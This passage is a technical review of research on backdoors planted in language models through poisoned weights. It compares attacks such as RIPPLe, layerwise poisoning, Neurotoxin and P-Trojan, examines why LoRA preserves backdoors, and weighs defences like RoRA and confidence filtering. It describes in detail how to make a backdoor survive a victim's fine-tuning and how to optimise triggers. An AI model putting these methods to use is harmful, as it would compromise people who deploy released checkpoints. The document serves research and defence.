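These results led Kurita and colleagues to suggest defending against the attack by fine-tuning with a learning rate close to the point where training diverges. How much this reduces performance depends on the model and the task. For an unpoisoned BERT, the harsher settings lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 92.9% to 90.9% and macro F1 on OffensEval from 80.2 to 79.3. For XLNet, they lowered SST-2 accuracy from 93.9% to 85.4%. For spam, any learning rate above 0.00002 made training diverge, so the victim could not raise it.

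The defence is also incomplete. RIPPLES still flipped at least half of the negative reviews on BERT and 28% to 40% on XLNet. Li, Song and colleagues later designed their layerwise attack to withstand high learning rates.

Victims who tune for accuracy will not usually choose such a rate. Yang and colleagues tried four learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005 on each of six datasets, and the highest worked best only on QQP. For the other five, including SST-2, the best rate was 0.00001 or 0.00002.

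In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), which studies a model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of words, fine-tuning at a high learning rate weakened the backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy. After 25 passes of clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 99% or 100% at learning rates up to 0.00003, whatever the weight decay. At 0.0001, it was 33% without weight decay, 69% with a decay of 0.01 and 0% with a decay of 0.1, while clean accuracy stayed at 99% or above. The paper attributes the erosion to strong regularisation, but the success rate fell to 33% even without weight decay. It also didn't fall steadily as weight decay rose, which suggests that results at this learning rate vary a good deal between runs.

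### When the victim leaves the poisoned weights frozen

In the cases so far, the victim retrains every parameter. With larger models, many people use methods that need less computation and leave the original parameters unchanged. LoRA keeps each weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor. For a 768 by 768 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 12,288. Prompt tuning also leaves the weight matrices unchanged and trains a few extra vectors that the model processes along with the input.

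The attack becomes much easier when the victim leaves the released weights unchanged and trains only a small addition to the model. Fine-tuning then cannot overwrite the poisoned weights, so the addition can counter the backdoor only by outweighing its effect on the output.

Zhao and colleagues measured the difference in 2024 on BERT, on RoBERTa (a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT) and on LLaMA, a generative model from Meta. They used three triggers: the word "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", and a particular sentence structure. In the poisoned examples they put the trigger only into texts that already belonged to the target class, which generally makes for a weaker backdoor than changing labels. The victim fine-tuned on SST-2, and the attacker had either IMDb as a proxy or SST-2 itself. These are the attack success rates:

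| Model | Trigger | Proxy, full fine-tuning | Proxy, LoRA | Victim's data, full fine-tuning | Victim's data, LoRA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | Word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 45.8% | 98.4% |
| | Sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 77.3% | 99.2% |
| | Structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| RoBERTa | Word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 44.7% | 100% |
| | Sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 27.5% | 100% |
| | Structure | 58.5% | 71.1% | 79.2% | 97.9% |
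| LLaMA | Word | 33.7% | 100% | 36.0% | 100% |
| | Sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| | Structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 92.3% | 98.6% |

Having the victim's data raises the average success rate from 43% to 66% under full fine-tuning and from 90% to 99% under LoRA. In all six cases with word or sentence triggers, an attacker with only proxy data did better against LoRA than an attacker with the victim's data did against full fine-tuning. The victim's training method therefore mattered more here than the attacker's knowledge of the data. The paper gives no success rates for unpoisoned models. These would matter most for the structural trigger, because rewriting a sentence can change a classifier's answer even without poisoning.

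Prompt tuning preserved the backdoors about as well as LoRA. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on RoBERTa, the backdoors had an average success rate of 90.4% after P-tuning v1 but 58.8% after the closely related P-tuning v2, which has more trainable parameters. The researchers take this as a sign that the number of trainable parameters decides how much a model forgets.

Their defence relies on the backdoor surviving fine-tuning. The victim makes a second copy of the poisoned model and uses one of these methods to fine-tune it on the same texts with random labels. The copy's confidence becomes low on ordinary inputs (near 50% when there are two classes) but stays high on inputs that contain the trigger. The victim then rejects any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 worked best.

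With the proxy and LoRA, the filter lowered the success rate of the word trigger from 99.7% to 7.9% on BERT and to zero on RoBERTa and LLaMA. It was less effective against the structural trigger, which still succeeded 29.0% of the time on LLaMA. The filter also rejects some clean inputs. In the worst LoRA case on SST-2, which was BERT with the sentence trigger, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.3%.

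LoRA does not preserve every backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a defender trains a second, harmless backdoor into an agent to try to displace the first. Across 100 pairs of backdoors, this erased the first one about 56% of the time. Whether the defender trained all the weights or used LoRA did not reliably predict the outcome. However, training in a new backdoor may disturb the old one more directly than clean fine-tuning does.

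### Why LoRA fails to erase backdoors

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that LoRA's update is too weak compared with the original weights and points in unhelpful directions. They dispute that the small number of trainable parameters is the main cause of the failure.

Their analysis concerns a single linear classifier. Let σ_pre be the largest singular value of the poisoned matrix W, which is the greatest factor by which W can stretch an input, and let σ_Δ be the same for the update BA. The margin on a triggered input is the score of the correct label minus the score of the attacker's label, so the backdoor fails once the margin is positive. Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe the directions: ρ_bd measures how strongly W favours the attacker's label on triggered inputs, ρ_cl how strongly the update favours the correct label on clean inputs, and ρ_tr how much the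 trigger can alter the update's effect. If ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr, the result is that the backdoor fails whenever

s > (ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ).

If σ_pre is 20, σ_Δ is 1, ρ_bd is 1, ρ_cl is 0.6 and ρ_tr is 0.2, then any s above 50 is enough. In the experiments, s was 2 for BERT and RoBERTa and 1 for LLaMA.

The published proof assumes that the triggered margin under W is at most a certain negative value, but a later step requires it to be at least that value. Setting ρ_bd to 1, its largest possible value, repairs the proof and raises the threshold. The condition is still sufficient but not necessary, and the proof is for a linear classifier, not a transformer with many layers.

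The measurements are consistent with the general idea. In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular value of LoRA's update was far below that of the original weights in every layer. When Luong and Chen multiplied the finished update for LLaMA by increasingly large factors, the attack's success rate stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply. But clean accuracy also fell at a factor of 128, so a victim can't rely on simply increasing the factor.

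They also suggest that LoRA learns little because the poisoned model can already do the task. This fits BERT, which classified 76% of SST-2 sentences correctly before any fine-tuning. It fits LLaMA less well, since LLaMA's accuracy rose from 51%, or chance, to around 96% with LoRA, yet the backdoor still worked every time.

Results from other low-rank methods somewhat support the view that rank is not decisive. On BERT with the word trigger, the attack success rate was 42.6% after fine-tuning with PiSSA and 35.1% with OLoRA, both LoRA variants, compared with 77.6% after full fine-tuning. With the sentence trigger, it was at least 99.9% for both variants.

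### A version of LoRA that forgets more

Luong and Chen's remedy, RoRA, changes LoRA in three ways. During training, it randomly switches off part of the original weights' contribution so that the update has to learn more of the task. It also penalizes the update for pointing in the same directions as the original weights, where the backdoor may lie. After training, it scales up the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value equals that of the original matrix.

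On SST-2, with IMDb as the attacker's proxy, RoRA lowered the word trigger's success rate from nearly 100% under LoRA to 7.5% on BERT, 6.5% on RoBERTa and 2.3% on LLaMA. The sentence trigger's success rate under RoRA was between 10.5% and 17.1%. Clean accuracy was at most 2.2 points below LoRA's. The random switching-off seems to account for much of the reduction. On RoBERTa, it alone lowered the word trigger's success rate to 10.3%, whereas the directional penalty alone left the sentence trigger's at 93.8%.

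The results are less clear on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The attacker's proxy was SST-2, a dataset for a different task, yet the attack still succeeded 98.3% to 100% of the time after full fine-tuning. These rates may overstate how well the attack works without data for the right task, because inserting a stray word or sentence can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. Luong and Chen's target class is label 0, which in CoLA means "unacceptable", so an unpoisoned model might often give the same answer. With RoRA, the word trigger succeeded only about 5% of the time on BERT and RoBERTa, which suggests that "mn" alone need not mislead a competent model. The sentence trigger still succeeded 60.1% and 74.9% of the time, and without an unpoisoned control we can't tell how much of that is due to the backdoor.

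Luong and Chen compared the best of several RoRA runs with figures for LoRA and full fine-tuning taken from Zhao and colleagues, which favours RoRA. A victim might also find RoRA hard to tune. On LLaMA, switching off 5% of the original weights instead of 10% left an attack success rate of 54.1%, while switching off 30% lowered clean accuracy to 88.6% and made the backdoor stronger again. A victim who doesn't know the trigger can measure the loss of accuracy but not the attack success rate.

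## Does poisoning the lower layers make the backdoor last longer?

Full fine-tuning changes every layer, but it may change some layers much less than others, and an attacker could put the backdoor in those. Li and colleagues' layerwise attack on BERT uses this idea. They assume that fine-tuning mainly changes the upper layers, those nearest the output, because the lower layers hold general knowledge of language that most tasks can use unchanged. Ordinary poisoning computes its loss from the last layer's output, so they expect it to put the backdoor mostly in the upper layers, where the victim's training overwrites it. In the two-parameter example, the upper layers would correspond to a, which fine-tuning resets, and the lower layers to b, which it doesn't change.

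### A loss at every layer

BERT produces a [CLS] representation after each of its twelve layers, although the victim's classifier uses only the last one. Li and colleagues pass all twelve through a single shared classifier, F, and add up the losses. Let Hⁱ be the [CLS] representation of a clean text after layer i, Ĥⁱ that of a text with the trigger, Y the correct label and Y_T the attacker's label. The loss is then

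L = Σᵢ [L_FT(F(Hⁱ), Y) + L_P(F(Ĥⁱ), Y_T)].

It is low when the classifier, reading any one of the layers, gives clean text its correct label and triggered text the attacker's.

The paper prints this equation with H and Ĥ exchanged. Under the paper's own definitions, the printed version would train the model to give the target label to clean text and the correct label to triggered text. This must be a slip, because the paper's general formula for poisoning and its description of the method both pair the trigger with the target label. The version for two-token triggers has the same problem.

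With the usual loss, training can build the backdoor in any of the layers, and changes near the top may be enough. The loss at layer 1 depends only on the embeddings, the first layer and the shared classifier, so training can lower it only by changing those. The first layer also affects all twelve representations, so it gets a gradient from all twelve pairs of losses, while the last layer gets a gradient from only one pair. RIPPLe's penalty could be combined with this loss, but Li and colleagues left it out to focus on the layers.

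### Results at high learning rates

The attacker poisoned BERT for five passes at a learning rate of 0.00002. The victim then fine-tuned it for three passes in batches of 32, at a learning rate of 0.0001 for film reviews and 0.00005 for spam. The target label was "negative" for reviews and "not spam" for emails, and each test text contained one trigger. The table gives label flip rates, with clean accuracy (F1 for spam) in brackets.

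| Victim's data | Attacker's data | Unpoisoned BERT | BadNet | RIPPLe | Layerwise |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9% (92.5) | 12.0% (90.4) | 18.0% (91.0) | 56.5% (89.5) |
| SST-2 | IMDb | | 14.4% (90.4) | 16.0% (90.5) | 51.0% (90.5) |
| IMDb | IMDb | 8.6% (93.5) | 17.7% (90.9) | 24.5% (90.3) | 44.0% (88.6) |
| IMDb | SST-2 | | 11.0% (89.9) | 11.5% (90.2) | 15.0% (90.0) |
| Enron | Enron | 0.4% (99.0) | 33.6% (98.2) | 20.4% (98.6) | 48.4% (98.4) |
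| Enron | Lingspam | | 2.0% (98.6) | 1.6% (98.7) | 2.4% (98.7) |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 0.7% (99.5) | 82.1% (99.4) | 85.2% (99.5) | 81.2% (99.0) |
| Lingspam | Enron | | 44.2% (99.5) | 36.2% (99.5) | 79.2% (99.4) |

The layerwise method did clearly better than the other two in five of the eight cases. On SST-2, it flipped more than half of the positive reviews at a learning rate that almost erased the BadNet backdoor. Using IMDb as a proxy reduced the share flipped by only 5.5 points. On Enron, the layerwise method's rate of 48.4% was more than twice RIPPLe's, but BadNet came closer, at 33.6%.

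The other three cases show no clear gain. When the attacker and victim both used Lingspam, all the methods worked about equally well. None worked when the attacker used Lingspam as a proxy for Enron. When the attacker used SST-2 and the victim used IMDb, the layerwise method reached only 15.0%, and the model already misclassified 10% of clean reviews.

Poisoning reduced accuracy on reviews whichever method the attacker used. When the attacker and victim had the same data, the layerwise models scored 3.0 points lower than an unpoisoned BERT on SST-2 and 4.9 lower on IMDb, while the BadNet models scored 2.1 and 2.6 lower. A victim who knew BERT's usual accuracy on IMDb might notice a gap of nearly five points. The layerwise models' extra loss may come from training the first few layers to classify by themselves, which could disturb the general features that later layers use.

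Kurita and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on spam diverged at any learning rate above 0.00002, but Li and colleagues used 0.00005 and got an F1 of 99.0 on Enron with an unpoisoned model. A victim with a spam dataset may therefore be able to raise the learning rate.

### How much of the advantage remains at ordinary settings

Li and colleagues give 0.00002 to 0.00005 as the normal range of learning rates for BERT, but their main sentiment results use 0.0001, twice the top of that range. They also plotted the label flip rate on SST-2 against the learning rate. At 0.00002, all the methods worked. At 0.00005, the BadNet and RIPPLe backdoors began to weaken, and at 0.00007 both had flip rates below 50%. The layerwise backdoor held up best at rates up to 0.0001, beyond which the model no longer learned the task properly. Its advantage is therefore largest at learning rates that few victims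 would choose.

Those learning rates are still plausible, however. At 0.0001, the unpoisoned BERT classified 92.5% of SST-2 sentences correctly, close to the 92.9% that Kurita and colleagues got at 0.00002. A cautious victim could use the higher rate, and it would nearly suffice as a defence against BadNet or RIPPLe. With layerwise poisoning, the backdoor would still work on about half of the reviews.

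The comparison leaves out embedding surgery, which added 12.6 points to RIPPLe's label flip rate in Kurita and colleagues' harsher test on SST-2. Surgery changes only the triggers' own embeddings, but Li and colleagues object that it changes those of popular words and would make the comparison unfair. The omission matters because embeddings lie below the first layer, so RIPPLES, the version with surgery, also puts part of its backdoor low in the model. The experiments show that layerwise poisoning beats a loss computed only at the top, but they don't test it against the strongest earlier attack.

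The experiments also don't separate the effect of the backdoor's position from the effect of the number of losses. The layerwise model trains on twelve pairs of losses instead of one, which might strengthen the backdoor regardless of which layers it is in. Summing the losses over the lower six layers in one model and the upper six in another would test the effect of position directly.

### More triggers in long texts

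A single trigger is a small part of an IMDb review, so Li and colleagues tested whether more triggers would help. The one-trigger results match those for the attacker who used SST-2 as a proxy, so the whole test presumably concerns that case.

| Triggers per IMDb review | BadNet | RIPPLe | Layerwise |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 14.5% | 40.4% |
| 10 | 37.0% | 17.5% | 55.7% |

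With ten triggers, the layerwise method did about as well on IMDb as it had on SST-2 with one. So the backdoor that seemed to fail at 15.0% had survived fine-tuning, but a single trigger was too weak to activate it in a long review. This also applies, to a lesser degree, to BadNet, which overtook RIPPLe once there were several triggers. Li and colleagues do not report how ten stray tokens affect an unpoisoned model, and some of the flips may come from the damage to the text.

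### Where the backdoors sit

Li and colleagues probed the models in two ways after the victim had fine-tuned them on SST-2. In one, they predicted the label from each layer's [CLS] representation in the model with the layerwise backdoor. The lower layers responded to the trigger and still classified clean text correctly. The label flip rate dropped in the top few layers.

This fits the premise, since the backdoor weakened in the layers that fine-tuning is supposed to change most. It also suggests why the attack succeeded only about half the time. The victim's classifier reads the last layer, so even if the lower layers keep the backdoor, its signal has to pass through upper layers that clean training has altered.

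For the other probe, they compared each triggered text with a copy in which a meaningless token such as "nm" replaced the trigger. They measured the Euclidean distance between the two texts' representations in four of the layers. A large distance at [CLS] means that the trigger has already affected the summary of the sentence at that depth. In a model fine-tuned from clean BERT, the trigger made little difference. In the RIPPLe model, the distance was very small in the lower layers and grew only higher up. In the layerwise model, the [CLS] representations already differed in the first layers.

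The distances show where the model reacts to the trigger, but the backdoor may depend on altered weights elsewhere. Swapping layers between a clean and a poisoned model is a more direct test. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) uses this method in federated learning to find the layers that matter, which it calls *backdoor-critical layers*. The attacker replaces one layer of the poisoned model at a time with its clean counterpart and records how far the backdoor's success rate falls. The attacker then copies the most important poisoned layers into the clean model, one after another, to see how many it takes to make the backdoor work. Applying this test to BERT before and after fine-tuning would show which layers carry each backdoor and which of them the victim's training disables.

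### Does fine-tuning really change the upper layers most?

Li and colleagues conclude from the two probes that standard fine-tuning changes only the weights of the top layers, but they did not measure how much the weights changed. Other research on BERT mostly supports a weaker version of the claim. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) compared attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, before and after fine-tuning. The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP, which tests whether questions are duplicates. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019) reset groups of layers in a fine-tuned model to their pretrained values and concluded that the upper layers are more task-specific.

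How much fine-tuning changes the lower layers depends on the task, though. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found that question answering and textual inference mainly affected the top layers, whereas dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical links between words, changed most of the model. A backdoor in the lower layers might therefore be much less likely to survive if the victim trains a parser than if they train a review classifier.

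According to *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), fine-tuning changes the representations in the upper layers more than those in the lower layers, but they stay close to the originals. Changes in representations are an imperfect guide to changes in weights, because each layer works on the output of the one below. Even if fine-tuning changed every layer's weights by the same amount, the differences in representations could accumulate from one layer to the next.

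*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in the weights themselves in newer decoder models, which generate text one token at a time. It covered Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2, the weight change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint, and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer. So fine-tuning also changes later layers more in decoders, but the early layers still changed about half as much as the last one. The measurements cover only the attention weight matrices, and a backdoor could equally well use the others.

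Zhao, Gong and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens on its way down through the layers. That may be part of the reason, but Adam's rescaling largely cancels differences in gradient size. How consistently the gradients point in one direction probably matters too.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000 models from twelve base models and also found that the upper layers changed more. But the amount of change best predicted improvements in performance in layers about 60% of the way up, so the largest changes were not the most consequential. Similarly, a small change in the right place might disable a backdoor that a large change elsewhere would leave intact. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared the hidden states of Gemma 3 1B before and after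 training on textual inference, and found a cosine similarity of 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22.

Some victims may choose to leave the lower layers unchanged when they fine-tune. Zhao, Gong and colleagues recommend training LoRA additions only in the middle of the model, which raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 on a school mathematics test from 28% to 37.5%. Anyone who follows this advice adds nothing to the lowest fifth of the layers, where a layerwise attacker would have put much of the backdoor.

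### Choosing individual weights instead of layers

An attacker can also look for stable weights individually. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) did this in federated learning, where honest devices keep training the shared model after the attacker has left. The attacker finds the small percentage of weights that the previous round's combined update changed most and leaves them out of the poisoned update. The rest of the attack is unchanged. In the two-parameter example, this would mean freezing a and training only b, which leads to (0, 2), where the backdoor survives.

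The Neurotoxin paper measured durability as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves before the backdoor's success rate falls below 50%. On a next-word prediction model trained on Reddit posts, Neurotoxin raised durability from 78 rounds to 123 for a three-word trigger and from 32 to 122 for a single common word. The gain was largest where honest training overwrote the ordinary backdoor fastest. This model was an LSTM, an older type of network than the transformer, though the experiments also included GPT-2.

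Masking more weights helped only up to a point, beyond which the attacker had too little freedom to plant the backdoor. In an image-classification experiment, masking about 1% also reduced the curvature of the backdoor's loss. This fits the second-order term in the expansion of L_P, which implies that each clean step weakens a backdoor less in a flatter region. However, when the server added random noise to the model, Neurotoxin's lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 41, a larger relative drop than the ordinary backdoor's, from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues explain that noise disturbs all weights alike, including the ones the attack relies on, which clean training barely changes.

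*SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2024) combined the choice of layers with the choice of weights and found no single rule for both. In an LSTM, a backdoor in the weights that process the current word was easy to implant but faded. It lasted longer when the attacker also poisoned the weights that carry context from earlier words. The attack worked best when it left out the 80% of current-word weights with the largest gradients. Leaving out context weights did not help, contrary to what Neurotoxin's reasoning would suggest.

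An attacker who publishes a checkpoint has a harder task, because they can't observe a previous round of the victim's training. They would have to estimate the victim's updates from a proxy dataset, as RIPPLe does. Large models may have enough weights that change little during fine-tuning for the attacker to choose from. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), 1% of the parameters accounted for 70.6% of the total change when a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 240 examples. But those parameters were ranked after training, and the attacker would need to predict the ranking beforehand, for data they have not seen.

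### Where backdoors sit in decoder models

Li and colleagues also assume that ordinary poisoning puts the backdoor in the upper layers, but this is less certain for decoders. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A trigger of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French or German. The researchers copied internal activations from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one and checked whether the output changed. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way up the layers, although nobody had used a layerwise loss.

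This does not mean that the whole backdoor is there. The attention heads that responded most to the trigger overlapped with those that normally control the output language, and in the 8-billion-parameter model some of these heads were near the top. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) describes a path through the entire model for the French trigger: early attention heads combine the trigger's tokens, the middle layers carry the signal, and the last layer turns it into French words. Disabling selected features reduced switching to French by up to 79 percentage points at layer 15 and by at most 6 points at layer 26, though the features found at layer 26 also isolated the trigger less well.

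A backdoor of this kind starts in layers that fine-tuning changes relatively little and ends in the layer that it changes most. But it also relies on the parts of the model that produce French, which a victim who wants a bilingual model would want to keep. Neither study fine-tuned the models to see whether the backdoor's location or its reliance on those parts matters more to its survival.

A backdoor planted later in a model's development may end up in later layers. Lasnier and colleagues cite Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025), who compared clean and poisoned 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and found that attention differed mainly in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues caution that such a comparison also reflects changes from the poisoning that are unrelated to the trigger.

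A backdoor that acts in the upper layers can still survive fine-tuning at ordinary learning rates. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, the model that reasons in hidden vectors processed clean and triggered inputs almost identically through the first half of its layers, and the two diverged only in the upper third. Yet the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning almost intact except at a learning rate of 0.0001, the rate Li and colleagues had used to test BERT.

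## Can a trigger be chosen so that clean training reinforces the backdoor?

RIPPLe and the layerwise attack keep the trigger fixed and optimize the weights. But the gradient of the poisoning loss L_P also depends on the trigger, so an attacker could search for a trigger that makes this gradient point in much the same direction as the gradient of the victim's loss. Each step of clean training would then also lower L_P. Before anyone tried this on a generative model, other researchers had kept the trigger fixed and edited the gradients during poisoning.

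### Editing the gradients during poisoning

In *A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, Naibin Gu and colleagues (2023) considered victims who freeze the pretrained model and train only a small added module. The attacker has to fit the backdoor into the module's few parameters, which the victim then trains further. This is much harder than poisoning the frozen weights. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, a BadNet backdoor in the frozen weights succeeded 97.9% to 100% of the time with each of four such training methods.

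Gu's group treats poisoning as learning two tasks at once, the clean one and the backdoor, which converge at different speeds. Their method evens out the size of the gradients across layers, so that a few layers don't receive most of the change, and removes conflicts between the two tasks' gradients within each layer. Such conflicts are usually removed by projection. For example, if one task's gradient is (1, 0) and the other's is (−1, 2), their inner product is −1, so they conflict. Subtracting the first gradient's component along the second leaves (0.8, 0.4), whose inner product with (−1, 2) is zero. To first order, a step using the edited gradient no longer harms the second task.

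The paper reports stronger attacks than earlier methods on both sentiment classification and spam detection. RIPPLe adds a penalty to the loss, whereas this method changes the updates directly. Both work only during the attacker's training, so neither can control the gradients when the victim later fine-tunes the model.

### P-Trojan's objective

Cui and colleagues call their attack P-Trojan. It first optimises the trigger, a short string of tokens τ added to the end of the prompt, and then plants the backdoor by ordinary training on clean and poisoned examples. The first stage looks for

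τ* = arg max (G_P · G_FT) / (‖G_P‖ ‖G_FT‖), the maximum being over τ,

where G_P and G_FT are the average gradients of the poisoning loss and the clean loss. The expression is the cosine of the angle between them.

RIPPLe's penalty ignores positive inner products, while this objective rewards them. The attacker could raise the raw inner product without limit by making both losses worse, but the cosine used here can't exceed 1.

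One weakness is that the search runs on the model before poisoning, and the second stage then changes the weights. The effect of a clean training step on the backdoor depends on the gradients at the released weights, and later on the gradients at each point the victim's training passes through. Good gradient alignment in the original model doesn't guarantee good alignment at any of these points. Once the backdoor works almost perfectly, the gradient of L_P is also so small that even good alignment helps very little.

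### The search, and two versions of the gradient

The attacker can't adjust a token by a small amount, so ordinary gradient descent won't find the trigger. P-Trojan uses the kind of search developed to find strings that make chatbots ignore their safety training. It uses gradients to estimate which trigger positions matter most and which replacement tokens look promising, tries random combinations of them, and keeps the combination with the highest cosine.

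The paper describes the cosine in two incompatible ways. The formula and the text use gradients with respect to the token embeddings from the final transformer layer, while the printed algorithm uses gradients with respect to all of the model's parameters. The formula also averages the gradients over the dataset before taking one cosine, whereas the algorithm takes a cosine for each example. The published version has the same discrepancy.

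Cui and colleagues justify the last-layer version by noting that distances become uninformative in spaces with billions of dimensions. That is a reason to distrust distances between gradients, but the first-order effect of a clean step is exactly the inner product over all the parameters, however many there are. The last-layer version takes less compute but doesn't measure that effect.

It is therefore unclear which gradients were used to compute the paper's main evidence on alignment, the cosines of 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for BadNet. The accompanying success rates match those of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the cosines cover only the last layer, they may not even predict whether a small step of clean training strengthens or weakens the backdoor.

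### How the experiments worked

The experiments used a 3-token trigger for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, a 10-token trigger for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion, and a 15-token trigger for the Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. According to the appendix by Cui and colleagues, 2,000 poisoned examples made up 40% of the attacker's training set. The backdoor made the model answer a review with a refusal.

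The victim fine-tuned the model in two rounds, each with three passes through the data. The first round used clean SST-2 reviews. The second used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

The table gives attack success rates. BadNet's trigger is a string of rare tokens, the same length as P-Trojan's. BadNet-CE optimises its trigger, as P-Trojan does, but for a low poisoning loss instead of a high cosine.

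| Model | Attack | At release | After reviews | After mathematics and code |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | BadNet | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| | BadNet-CE | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | BadNet | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| | BadNet-CE | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | BadNet | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| | BadNet-CE | 100% | 77% | 29% |
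| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the two larger models, BadNet-CE is a much better comparison for P-Trojan than BadNet, whose backdoor was already weak at release. BadNet-CE had the same success rate as P-Trojan at release and a trigger of the same length, but on the larger Qwen model its success rate later fell to 4% while P-Trojan's stayed at 100%. Optimising the trigger alone therefore doesn't explain P-Trojan's persistence.

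BadNet-CE still isn't a perfect control. Its trigger is chosen to make the model refuse even before poisoning, so the model may have had less to learn from poisoning. Two backdoors that both succeed every time can have very different values of L_P. The paper doesn't report these values, so P-Trojan's backdoor might have been stronger at release. Each result also seems to come from one trigger and one run.

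Cui and colleagues conclude that optimising the trigger matters more as models grow. They tested only three models from two families, none with more than 1.5 billion parameters. These are too few to establish the trend, especially since the length of the trigger changed along with the model.

The victim's clean training was also rather light. The first round used 5,000 reviews, while Kurita and colleagues' victim trained BERT on about 60,000 for the same number of passes. The paper doesn't report the victim's learning rate, even though that setting affected RIPPLES the most.

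### What happens when the victim stops training on reviews

The near-perfect results after training on mathematics and programming depend partly on the victim continuing to train on reviews. In that round, the training data for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and the Llama model included 2,000 clean SST-2 examples. Developers mix in earlier data, a practice called replay, to keep a model from forgetting an earlier task. Without replay, P-Trojan's success rate on the larger Qwen fell to 67%.

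It is less clear whether the second round used replay for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. According to the caption of the results table, it did, but the appendix lists replay only for the other two models. If the appendix is right, the smallest model kept a 99% success rate without any further reviews, and the decline to 67% isn't typical.

Cui and colleagues also tried FREEZE, which leaves some parameters fixed during the second round. The backdoor kept its 100% success rate, and the model still classified 95.0% of reviews correctly, but it solved only 9.8% of the programming tasks, compared with 45.8% when the victim trained everything. The backdoor's survival under FREEZE isn't much evidence for gradient alignment either, since LoRA, which also leaves parameters unchanged, preserved ordinary backdoors.

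The order of the rounds made little difference. When the victim trained on mathematics and code first, the success rate was 99% after that round and 98% after the clean reviews that followed. Cui and colleagues don't say whether the first round included replay. If it didn't, the 99% is hard to reconcile with the 67% in the original order.

The attack also worked when GSM8K was poisoned instead of SST-2. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, its success rate was 100% at both later stages. A backdoor planted with SST-2 also kept its 100% success rate after fine-tuning on SST-5, which has five review classes instead of two. So the effect isn't limited to one target task, at least in that model.

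### A poisoned model that was worse at mathematics

A victim might notice that the poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter model is less accurate than it should be. After both rounds, the P-Trojan version solved 41% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 58.9% for an unpoisoned model and about 55% for models with the BadNet and BadNet-CE backdoors. It also classified 87.8% of reviews correctly, compared with 93.6% for the unpoisoned model. The abstract's claim that the attack preserves clean accuracy doesn't hold for this model.

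In the main results, P-Trojan's GSM8K scores are all whole percentages, while the other attacks' scores have two decimal places. This suggests that P-Trojan was tested on only about 100 problems. The sampling error on a score of 41% would then be about five points, which is too small to explain an 18-point gap.

However, the poisoned checkpoint doesn't seem to have lost the ability to learn mathematics. With the order of the rounds reversed, it solved 57.2% of the problems after the first round and 58.2% after the second. With FREEZE, it solved 58.2% in the original order. The other two P-Trojan models did about as well on GSM8K as their unpoisoned counterparts (35% against 34.7% for the smaller Qwen, and 13% against 11.1% for Llama). The paper doesn't identify what about this particular sequence of training hurt the larger Qwen.

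An attacker who optimises the trigger also can't make it a company name that ordinary users will type anyway, because the tokens come from the search. The backdoor is still detectable inside the model, since a detector that examines internal activations flagged 99% of the triggered inputs.

### Whether clean training reinforced the backdoor

These experiments show that a backdoor can survive clean training, but not that clean training strengthens it. Every P-Trojan model started with a success rate of 100%, so the rate could not rise. Reinforcement would have to appear as a fall in L_P on triggered inputs, or as a rise in the success rate of a backdoor that was deliberately weak at release, and Cui and colleagues measured neither.

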